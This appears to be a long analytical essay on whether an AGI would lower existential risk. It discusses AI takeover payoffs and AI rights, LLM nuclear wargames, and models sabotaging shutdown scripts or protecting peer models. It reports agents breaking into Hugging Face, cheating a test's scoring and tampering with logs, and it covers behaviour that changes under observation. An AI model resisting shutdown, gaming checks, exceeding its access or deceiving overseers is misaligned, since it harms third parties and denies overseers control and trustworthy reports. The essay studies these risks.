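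Trade can benefit an AGI even if it does everything better than people. Suppose that in an hour it can design 100 computer chips or repair ten machines, while a person can repair five machines but can't design chips. The AGI could design ten chips in the time it takes to repair one machine, so it gains if a person will do the repair for anything worth less than ten chips. But the person also needs food, land and energy. If the AGI could seize these and use them to run a robot that repaired 50 machines an hour, it might gain more than it would by trading. The gains from trade therefore depend on people being able to keep what they own.

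Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, goes further than Salib and Goldstein. She argues that controlling AIs by threatening to delete or retrain them teaches them to deceive, and is bound to fail once they surpass people in speed and intelligence. She considers a permanent worldwide ban the safest course in principle but thinks nobody could enforce it. She instead proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract", in which AIs would own the computers they depend on and their own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Deleting an AI would be a crime. In return, AIs would pay taxes, obey the law and contribute to the economy.

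In her view, a superintelligence would seize power mainly because people can turn it off. Under Shulman's rule, removing this threat might help. Suppose an AGI values a successful attack at 100, secure cooperation at 90, and both a failed attack and being deleted at 0. If it sees a five-in-nine chance that people will delete it even if it cooperates, cooperation is worth only 90 × 4/9 = 40, and attacking is the better choice when the chance of success is above 40%. A right to continued existence that the AGI fully trusted would raise this threshold to 90%.

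The same right could also make an attack more likely to succeed. Before it had any rights, the AGI might have had a 30% chance of winning, making an attack worth 30, while cooperation was worth 40. If owning money and computers raised its chance to 95%, an attack would be worth 95, more than the 90 cooperation would now bring. Sekatskaya would also protect AIs from changes they don't consent to. Developers would then need a misaligned AGI's permission for the kind of retraining that greatly reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiments.

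Sekatskaya expects people to extend rights gradually as both sides earn trust. This is more cautious than granting all rights at once, but a weak AGI's good behaviour is limited evidence of how it will behave when it is strong, because even a selfish AGI would cooperate while it was weak. She also leaves open how to count AIs that can copy themselves. If every copy had full rights, an AGI could quickly multiply its legal claims by copying itself.

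She gives several reasons for a superintelligence to keep the contract once it has these rights. It may have come to share some human values. Other AIs would help to stop a takeover attempt because it would threaten them too. A war could also destroy the human-maintained power stations, chip factories and supply chains it relies on, and it could have secure peace instead.

That gives an AGI that depends on human workers a strong reason to cooperate. But Sekatskaya accepts that robots might eventually do all this work, and she doesn't claim that the contract would guarantee peace. Other AIs might not protect people either. They would have a reason to stop a rival that threatened them, but they might tolerate one that attacked only people, especially if it shared what it took. AIs that needed one another could also make a contract that left people out.

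Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century. He imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak to resist or to make people feel their resentment. He thought people should treat such creatures gently, but that the rules of justice, such as respect for property, would not apply to them, because those rules exist for their usefulness to people who depend on one another. If he was right, a contract based only on mutual advantage protects humans for as long as AIs need or fear them. After that, humans' safety would depend on the AIs' kindness, the kind of value this defence of premise 3 was supposed not to rely on.

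An AGI's self-interest therefore protects people most early on, when it still depends on them and isn't sure it could defeat them. Developers could use that period to improve its values or their means of control. Putting the AGI in charge of humanity's decisions would shorten that period, because people would give up much of the power that makes cooperation worthwhile for it. Tarsney's analysis of near-absolute power suggests that an AGI that already had such control would have little to gain from bargaining with people.

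## How current AI systems behave in relevant tests and incidents

Arguments about instrumental goals and bargaining usually concern ideal agents. Existing AI systems are far from ideal, but their behaviour is still evidence for or against the claim that an AGI would make humanity safer. Researchers have put language models in command of imaginary nuclear powers, tried to switch models off in the middle of a task, and investigated a real break-in by a company's own AI agents. Failures caused by confusion should become rarer as systems reason better, but failures caused by skilful pursuit of the wrong goal may become more dangerous. People often overlook this difference and treat today's failures as a forecast.

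### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model first assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different.

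The table shows in what share of its games each model reached each stage. Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller and meant for use against armed forces, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

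At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suspects that its training, which rewarded answers that people approved of, made it tend toward restraint, but that this tendency failed when the alternative was certain defeat. He couldn't test this from outside OpenAI, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

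Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began as smaller actions. The game occasionally replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one, to represent technical failures and unauthorised acts. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into a full nuclear exchange. Payne set the chance of such an accident at 5% to 15% per nuclear action. At 10%, a leader who takes ten nuclear actions has about a 65% chance of at least one accident. A player that wanted to avoid all-out war and took this risk seriously would have hesitated before the first strike.

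The games also give some mixed evidence about premise 2. Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves were off by an average of 85 points on a scale up to 1,000, the smallest error of the three models. Yet Claude used tactical nuclear weapons most often. In one game it identified a likely error in its own reasoning, writing that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but still threatened a strategic attack on the same turn. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

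### Whether the game or the model caused the escalation

Under Payne's rules, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Some scenarios included a warning to a leader that the opportunity might not come again, and the profile of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk. A model playing to win therefore had good reason to escalate, and its escalation may have been a sensible response to a dangerous game.

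Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found evidence by accident that the aims given to AI systems can affect whether they escalate a conflict. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, with AI players. In the first two, the players set their own aims and avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

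They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a list, so they don't know which difference mattered. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Private doubts about using them rarely reach the texts models learn from.

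If League and Dawson are right, the objective led to the escalation. That would weaken the case for letting an AGI make such decisions, because a government that put one in charge of a dispute would presumably give it an objective. If Panda and Reddie are right, developers could reduce the problem by training models on more accounts of restraint, but only if they knew the problem existed.

Models recommend nuclear use much less often when asked one-off questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on crisis scenarios written by international relations experts. In each scenario, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats.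 Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

These figures are less reassuring than they look beside Payne's, because a crisis involves many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side had a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, and these chances were independent, at least one side would use them in about 46% of games of that length.

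The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which could reflect sound strategy or a stereotype.

Other details that should be irrelevant also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a game in which only one of two countries had nuclear weapons. Several of the nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A president who relied on such a model would get advice that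 depended partly on how the question was written.

### Models and human experts

No country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers since 1945, so Payne's models look far more reckless than human leaders. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, though in Ketov's account of the submarine B-59, fear nearly led to a launch. Payne also points out that eighty years without a nuclear war may be partly luck. More importantly, the comparison is between moves in a game and decisions in the real world. League and Dawson note that people who play wargames are also biased towards action, and no humans played Payne's game, so nobody knows what they would have done under its rules.

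The most direct comparison is an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). It gave the same wargame to 214 national-security experts, working in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the game, small Chinese vessels confront an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. The players first advise the president on when to fire and whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon. The weapon then misfires, causing Chinese casualties, and the players advise on what to do next. They can choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

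GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon handle targeting.

The models' choices were more aggressive overall when the researchers had them write out a team's discussion before giving its decision, rather than asking for the decision straight away. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the discussions grew longer. Payne describes the study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than people, but its results are less clear.

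The comparison also isn't quite fair, because Lamparth and colleagues asked the models to imitate human teams rather than recommend what they judged best. The models imitated people poorly. The players they simulated hardly ever disagreed, and their decisions did not change significantly whether the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath.

Lamparth and colleagues also mention early attempts by the American military to replace human players with computer models. Play became more "rational", and nuclear use increased. Those programs had little in common with language models, but the episode is a warning about premise 2. A program can be more rational than people by a game's standards because it leaves out what people care about beyond the game.

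A fairer test would have experts and current models play the same game with the same instructions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers 3,604 simulated games about a dispute over Greenland, none with human players, and recommends this kind of comparison as the best next step. The studies by Payne, Jensen and Lamparth don't settle whether current models are more or less likely than people to escalate a crisis.

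### Attempts to switch models off

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that switched it off. Some models changed or disabled the script and carried on. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs in the first experiments. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

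Palisade then extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish their task. The results varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instructions. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions.

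Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more ordinary explanation for these results than a drive to survive. Researchers there studied Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's test and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main job. It had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, similarly concluded that apparent alignment failures sometimes have mundane causes. It left open whether the resistance would return if the model were under more pressure to finish.

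Ambiguous instructions can't explain all of the resistance to shutdown. Palisade also told models that they must allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, this reduced resistance in most models, but o3 still resisted in some runs, and Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%.

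Google DeepMind's explanation is evidence against a survival drive, but the argument for instrumental convergence does not assume one. A model that disables an off switch to finish some problems behaves like Omohundro's chess robot on a small scale. The danger in Palisade's test is limited because the task soon ends, as it does for the robot that fetches coffee. Gemini also complied once it had a clear instruction, which is encouraging, but developers would have to foresee each such conflict and settle it in advance.

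*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) warns against inferring too much from the tests. It distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results support the weaker claim. The paper suggests that, for twelve of the thirteen models, most of the results could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

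Later experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a history of good relations in 99.7% of trials, even though the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing a goal. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves once it removed such language, which companies rarely use in practice.

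Gemini gained no obvious benefit from protecting another model, so the result may reflect what it had learned about loyalty from human writing more than instrumental reasoning. Whatever the cause, the result casts some doubt on Sekatskaya's hope that other AIs would help people stop a takeover, since AIs that protect one another from being switched off might not do so reliably.

### The Hugging Face break-in

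In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes an attack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

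About 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to be working in its own isolated environment. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every part of the test, a cybersecurity exercise called ExploitGym. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. OpenAI also published a technical report on the attack.

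The agents were trying to get a high score, and everything Greenblatt describes them doing served that goal. This is close to what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. The agents showed considerable instrumental rationality in dividing up the work, sharing what they learned and keeping going for days. This skill is why the attack succeeded, but it gave them no reason to respect a company that happened to be in the way.

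This incident is the most serious evidence here against premise 3, because it happened outside a simulation and hurt a third party, but it is a single case. Agents practise hacking in ExploitGym, so an attack was more likely there than in ordinary office work, and there is no count of similar tests in which agents kept to the rules. OpenAI also controlled the investigators' access. The investigators state that, except where noted in their report, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, still objected to "extremely restrictive terms" and called for investigators with legal powers.

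Another comment there quotes an agent that refused to take part because it had worked out that a different agent was probably attacking Hugging Face, which it called malicious. This case suggests that similar agents don't always agree, although copies of an AGI might obey an order that would divide a human army. The refusal didn't stop the other agents, and rare behaviour is almost certain to appear in a large enough group. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.5% chance of starting an unauthorised plan, the chance that at least one would do so is about 99.8%. The others could then copy the plan from a shared message board.

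The attack also weakens one of the main reasons for an AGI to cooperate. Under Shulman's rule, an attack's chance of success matters, and isolating a system is one way to lower it. Axios concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment, and reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

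### Whether more capable models behave better

More capable models misbehave less in some tests but not in others, so the evidence that greater rationality makes AI systems safer is mixed. GPT-3.5 was more willing than GPT-4 or GPT-4o to fire on Chinese vessels, and recent Claude models no longer resort to blackmail in Anthropic's test. But o3 was OpenAI's most capable model when it sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 runs out of 100. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments, the most extreme behaviour came from Gemini 3 Pro, which is more powerful than Gemini 3 Flash.

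None of these comparisons isolates the effect of ability, because developers change a model's safety training as they make it more capable. A clean comparison would improve a model's reasoning and leave the rest of its training unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues did nearly the reverse with Claude Sonnet 4.

Even a real improvement in behaviour might not reduce the danger. Suppose an older model attempts something harmful in 10% of tempting situations and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, so that 0.1% of the situations end in harm. If a newer model makes the attempt in only 2% of such situations but succeeds half the time, 1% of them end in harm, ten times as many as with the older model.

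Some of the failures in these studies would probably be less common in a far more rational system. Its answer about a nuclear strike shouldn't change because the question is in Japanese, and it shouldn't give five different answers to the same question. League and Dawson found that in their simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, apparently because the model was repeating the historical record. Better reasoning could also correct Gemini's confusion about which instruction took priority, provided the system aimed to follow the right one.

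Greater rationality would not fix the behaviour that served a goal. A better strategist ordered to win a border dispute would still use nuclear weapons if it expected them to work and gave little weight to the deaths. It would, however, be less likely than people or current models to blunder into a war that didn't serve its goals. Agents that aimed only for a high score would have no reason to leave Hugging Face alone unless they expected to get caught, and more capable agents would be better at avoiding detection.

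Tests may also become less informative. Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail far less often when it wrote that it was in a test, so good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence about a system that can tell it is being observed. Wijk and colleagues could study the Hugging Face agents' goals partly because the agents had discussed their plans in writing. Those agents had already tried to alter the logs, and a more capable group might have left no written record.

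## Comparing existential risk with and without the AGI

Premise 4 holds that an AGI would add less existential risk than it removed. Whether that is true depends on four quantities:

- r is the existential risk over some period under human decision-making, leaving out the risk from the AGI itself.
- s is the share of r that comes from errors of reasoning.
- f is the fraction of those errors that the AGI would prevent.
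- d is the chance that the AGI itself causes an existential catastrophe.

With the AGI, there is a chance d that it causes a catastrophe. If it doesn't, humanity still faces whatever remains of the original risk. The total is

d + (1 − d) × r × (1 − s × f),

which is lower than r only if

d < r × s × f ÷ (1 − r × (1 − s × f)).

If r is 0.05, s is 0.5 and f is 0.8, the AGI reduces the original risk by 40%, from 5% to 3%. The break-even value of d is then 0.02 ÷ 0.97, or about 2.1%. These inputs and those in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured s or f.

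| Change from the example | Break-even d |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| r = 0.01 | 0.4% |
| r = 0.2 | 9.1% |
| s = 0.1 | 0.4% |
| s = 0.9 | 3.7% |
| f = 0.2 | 0.5% |
| f = 1 | 2.6% |

The break-even value can never exceed r, because an AGI can't remove more risk than there is. Ord's estimates put the risk this century from everything except unaligned AI at only about 7%. If d were 10%, his figure for unaligned AI, the AGI would raise total risk even if it removed every other danger. But Ord was estimating the risk from whatever AI the world ends up building, and an unusually careful project might pose less risk.

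The formula may understate the benefits. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) suggested that a well-designed AI could help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks. Some of those risks don't come from bad reasoning. If an AGI removed 90% of r by any means, the break-even d in the example would rise to 4.5%. The formula may also overstate the benefits, since an adviser that confused leaders during a crisis could cause more errors than it prevented. Then f would be negative, and no value of d would be low enough to break even.

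### How greater rationality affects both sides

The chance d that an AGI causes a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals is the chance that those goals conflict with human survival or control, multiplied by the chance that an AGI with such goals succeeds. If these chances are 10% and 20%, d is 2%, just below the break-even point.

Greater rationality should raise f. It may also make an agent whose goals conflict with human goals more likely to succeed, since it would be better at planning and at hiding its plans. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the chance of losing control of AI agents may rise with their capabilities, because escaping human control takes skills such as deception and hacking. They expect the resulting damage to increase too.

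The next table compares three imaginary AGIs, each with a 10% chance of conflicting goals. As before, r is 0.05 and s is 0.5.

| AGI | f | Chance of success if goals conflict | d | Break-even d | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least rational | 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Middle | 0.8 | 20% | 2% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Most rational | 0.95 | 50% | 5% | 2.4% | 7.5% |

The most rational AGI prevents the most human errors but is also the only one that makes humanity less safe. Its benefits are limited because f can't exceed 1, while its chance of success can keep rising towards certainty. To bring existential risk down to the level without the AGI, its developers would have to reduce the chance of conflicting goals from 10% to just under 5%.

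Other inputs would give a different result. Greater rationality would add little danger if even the least rational AGI was almost sure to succeed. An AGI with good goals could also cause a catastrophe by accident, and better reasoning should make that less likely. If the least rational AGI in the table had a separate 3% chance of such an accident, its total risk would be about 7.1%, nearly as high as the most rational one's.

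### Risks over time and at a transition

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks, which other writers call transition risks. A state risk accumulates as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition. The chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, is greater over a thousand years than over ten. A transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and humanity faces it once.

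Much of r is state risk, so the comparison depends on the period it covers. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and a successful AGI cuts it to 0.06%, the break-even d is about 2% over 50 years, 4% over 100 and 18% over 500. A supporter of AGI can therefore justify a much larger initial risk by choosing a longer period.

That argument assumes that people would find no other way to reduce the background risk for 500 years. It also treats the danger from the AGI as a single event, but developers may keep replacing or retraining the system, and its goals could go wrong later. If the AGI carried its own risk of 0.05% every year, the total would be 0.11% a year, and no period would be long enough to justify building it.

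Developers can also delay deployment to make the AGI safer. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* models when they should deploy it, assuming that a successful superintelligence would secure humanity's future. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than background risk lowers the chance of surviving until deployment.

Suppose the danger of deployment falls by 10% each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year. When the danger is 20%, waiting another year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. That is a relative gain of 2.5%, far more than the 0.1% background risk. When the danger is 1%, waiting another year raises the chance of success only from 99% to 99.1%, a gain about equal to the background risk. Under these assumptions, humanity should wait until the danger has fallen to about 1%. If safety work stopped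 making progress, deploying even a very dangerous system would eventually be better in this model than never deploying one, because a constant background risk makes extinction certain in the end.

The essay adds that a government worried about its own survival would accept more danger than is best for humanity. If it saw a 1% annual chance of being destroyed in a war, the same calculation would lead it to deploy at a danger of about 9%. Binder infers that publishing a safety technique could backfire by reducing the danger just enough for such a government to deploy. That is possible, but in this model the government would have deployed anyway once the danger fell to 9%. The technique does harm only if the extra delay would have been useful, for instance by giving other countries time to negotiate.

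### Bostrom's paper on timing

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses similar reasoning but accepts far more danger because it counts the deaths of people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that these people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and launching has a probability x of killing everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

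The paper then allows for waiting while safety improves. An average of 40 years left to live corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, 25 times the extinction rate in the example above. The table applies the paper's basic model and Binder's model to a danger that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| What waiting costs | Annual rate | Wait | Danger at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of existing people | 2.5% | 9 years | 19% |
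| Risk of human extinction | 0.1% | 38 years | 1% |

Only the second row is about existential risk. The choice of standard changes the acceptable danger by a factor of about 20, even though the forecasts of AI safety are identical.

The timing of a pause matters under either standard. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after an AGI-ready system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. A pause at that stage would reduce d more than one of the same length much earlier or later.

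However, researchers may struggle to tell when d is low enough. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% danger would pass ten such tests in a row about 35% of the time, and one with a 2% danger would do so about 82% of the time. A perfect record would therefore be only weak evidence that the danger was 2% and not 10%. With a break-even point of 2.1%, the system with a 2% danger would make humanity safer, but the one with a 10% danger would not.

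In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his analysis supports any particular policy by itself, and long delays are sometimes the best option in his models. But the paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", does encourage speed until AGI exists, and a developer that reached AGI quickly might find it hard to stop.

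### If someone else builds it anyway

The formula compares a world with the AGI to one without it. A developer may not have that choice, because a less careful rival might build one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will build one if the careful developer holds back, and that the rival's AGI has a d of 10%. If the rival's AGI would reduce other risks as much as the careful developer's, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 12.7% if the rival builds it and 5% if nobody builds one. Holding back therefore leaves an average risk of 8.85%, and the careful developer's break-even d rises from 2.1% to about 6%.

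This is a good argument for a developer that really is safer and can prevent the rival from deploying. If it can't, its own AGI only adds to the danger. If its d is 6% and the rival still has a 50% chance of building a system with a d of 10%, the total risk is about 13%, compared with about 9% if the careful developer holds back. Every developer can also tell itself that its rivals are less careful, and trying to get ahead of them may make it hurry.

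Standard investment theory predicts that investors facing extreme uncertainty will delay, yet the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains this as a preemption game, in which waiting gives a rival the chance to move first. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states that gain technical knowledge at a partly random pace, so the one behind can overtake the leader. A careful developer therefore can't assume that it will keep its lead long enough to finish its safety work.

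An agreement to pause would help all the competitors if they kept to it. Yudkowsky and his co-authors thought in 2010 that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. Bostrom adds that a pause could push the work into secret programmes or less cooperative countries, and that strict enforcement could lead towards worldwide tyranny, which might itself be an existential catastrophe. But a developer that treats a rival's AGI as inevitable has no incentive to seek an agreement, so its estimate of that 50% matters as much as its estimate of d.

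### Reasoning without goals or control

Another option is to use an AGI's reasoning without letting it pursue goals or make decisions. Bengio and his colleagues proposed such a system in 2025, called "Scientist AI". Its world model would generate theories to explain observations, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI would itself pose an existential risk only if it combined intelligence, the ability to act in the world and goals of its own. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals and be able only to give probabilities. In training, it would treat most human writing as claims people have made and estimate whether they are true. It should then learn to explain why people lie or seek power without learning to imitate them.

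In the formula, such a system would have a lower d than a decision-making AGI. It would probably also have a lower f, because people could ignore it. Suppose f falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and d from 2% to 0.3%. The total risk is then about 4.3%, compared with 4.9% for the decision-making AGI in the earlier example. The decision-making AGI would be safer only if its d were below about 1.3%.

The Scientist AI proposal also aims to keep danger from rising with capability. The system's training has a single best solution, which is the correct probabilities given the data and the system's starting assumptions. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution. If this works, making Scientist AI more rational would raise f without raising d.

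Developers could also use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high. A guardrail that stopped 90% of catastrophic plans would help a great deal against a single attempt, but an agent that could keep trying different plans would probably get one through. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

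One objection is that predictions can change what they predict. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if it announces that the bank is safe, the bank may survive. Both predictions would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should make. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a predictor scored against what actually happens could choose whichever self-fulfilling answer it prefers, and so act as an agent again. In a nuclear crisis, a forecast of an enemy attack could similarly provoke one.

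Under the 2025 proposal, the predictor would estimate what would happen if its prediction had no effect on the world. This removes the opportunity for influence, but the prediction may be wrong once people hear it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on training instead. The predictor would learn from a fixed set of data, and developers would never reward it for the effects of its predictions. Where several predictions would each be self-fulfilling, separate software would choose among them by explicit rules that people can check. People would still have to make the value judgement about which outcomes those rules should favour.

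The 2026 paper also tries to put a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It argues that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that few possible predictors would do so by accident. The chance of getting one is at most

C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most 0.1%. If C were 100,000, the limit would be 10%. The paper gives reasons to expect the limit to be small but measures neither R nor C. It also sets out requirements for separating facts from claims, but not a finished method for doing so.

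The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or dangers that the data don't reveal. A perfectly honest predictor trained only on what the Castle Bravo physicists knew might have missed the lithium-7 reaction too. A single wrong estimate could also start a war during a false alarm like the one in 1983. The paper acknowledges that a predictor may have learned things it can't express in words, so its stated reasons could omit something important. The online essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* goes further, predicting that Scientist AI will suffer the same kinds of alignment failure as AI agents.

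People could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly acting on its answers, as Armstrong warned about oracles. According to the 2025 proposal, technical measures alone can't prevent this. LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, says the formal safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor, and it is now researching such agents. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he had focused heavily on predictors that aren't agents and could have explained the idea better.

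The incentives to make this change are strong. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight and favour fully autonomous agents. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". If a company's system only gives advice, the company has to pay people to act on it and wait while they decide. But those people can refuse the advice, which helps keep d low.

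Scientist AI would give great power to whoever could use it, even if nobody turned it into an agent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that advice meant for defence might also let the defender sabotage an opponent first. A government with exclusive access could use accurate predictions to win a war or suppress its critics. Giving several rival governments access to Scientist AI would reduce that advantage, but more people would then have the chance to turn it into an agent.
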